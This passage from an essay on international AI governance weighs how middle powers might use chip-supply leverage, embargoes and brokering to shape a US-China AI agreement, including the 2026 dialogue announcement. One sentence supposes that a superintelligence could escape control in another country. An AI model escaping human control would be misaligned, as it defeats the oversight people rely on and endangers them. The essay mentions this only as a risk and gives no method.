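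He calls the proposal by Conjecture and ControlAI "admirably honest" about what success would require, but thinks it could not win support. He argues that once governments had started to coerce the United States, they could not back out safely, and each would benefit from deserting the others. He describes the plan as a threat to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure, but the coalition would begin with trade restrictions and use sabotage only as a last resort. His point about desertion applies to the trade restrictions as well.

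Leicht also thinks such campaigns do harm, because they make safety look like a foreign attempt to regulate American business and ask governments to spend scarce influence on a benefit the whole world would share. He would rather middle powers prepare for AI they cannot control, by defending themselves against misuse and keeping some of the income that might otherwise flow to American companies.

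His argument is strong on what middle powers are likely to do but weaker on what they could do. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain "have real leverage" but says using it would be "economically suicidal". He also warns that they might use it anyway if AI damaged their economies badly enough. His objection is about the economic damage of using that leverage, and whether that damage is too great depends on how large a government believes the risk from AI to be.

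Suppose an embargo would cost a chip-supplying country 10 percent of one year's income, and its people value their future at 30 years' income. The embargo is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by at least a third of a percentage point. If the government accepts the 10 percent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues start from, the embargo needs only a one in thirty chance of removing the danger. But if it puts the risk at one in ten thousand, it could not justify the embargo even if it were certain to work.

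The sum leaves out the temptation to let another supplier act first. It also leaves out retaliation, which might be the greatest harm to countries such as Taiwan and South Korea that rely on American military protection. Leicht is probably right that no supplier will use its full leverage soon, because none has said that it takes the risk of extinction seriously enough to do so. But a supplier could start with smaller demands, such as requiring buyers to report where they install the chips if they want exports to continue. This would help to verify a later agreement and cost far less than an embargo.

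Abungu and colleagues make a political argument against leaving everyone else out. They expect governments that have to fight for a place in the talks to distrust the result, and many voters in rich countries to object to excluding most of the people the technology will affect. Leicht's alternative would not remove the need for an agreement. Better defences could protect a middle power from criminals who misuse AI, but probably not from a superintelligence that escaped control in another country.

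### Brokers and the US–China dialogue

Middle powers could also broker agreements between the two frontier states, a role that depends more on being trusted by both than on being able to hurt them. South Korea, Singapore and India are plausible candidates. South Korea makes chips that both frontier states need, Singapore has long experience negotiating trade rules that include China, and India has a market that neither wants to lose.

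Countries that have tried to broker agreements between the United States and China have a mixed record so far. South Korea obtained a detailed text on catastrophic risks in Seoul, but China did not support it. India persuaded both countries to sign a text in New Delhi, but that text named no catastrophic risks. China may also doubt India's neutrality because India belongs to Pax Silica. Singapore helped to lead the WTO talks on digital trade, but the United States and China now disagree about the result. Only Britain, at Bletchley, has persuaded both to endorse a warning about catastrophe, and that text committed them to very little.

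The United States and China have begun to discuss AI without a mediator. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November. The incident channel can keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit which AI models companies may train.

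The dialogue, as announced, is bilateral, so other states cannot veto decisions or mark draft text as disputed. They can lobby either government separately, as American allies presumably will, but the two governments can ignore them with few consequences while they are only exchanging information.

That could change if the talks progressed towards limits. Scher and colleagues outline a path in which the United States and China first open secure channels, then notify each other of large training runs and finally negotiate binding limits. Other countries would join gradually, at first by voluntarily reporting their data centres and largest models. Countries with many chips would have the most to report, and the best chance to ask for something in return before the two governments settled the terms.
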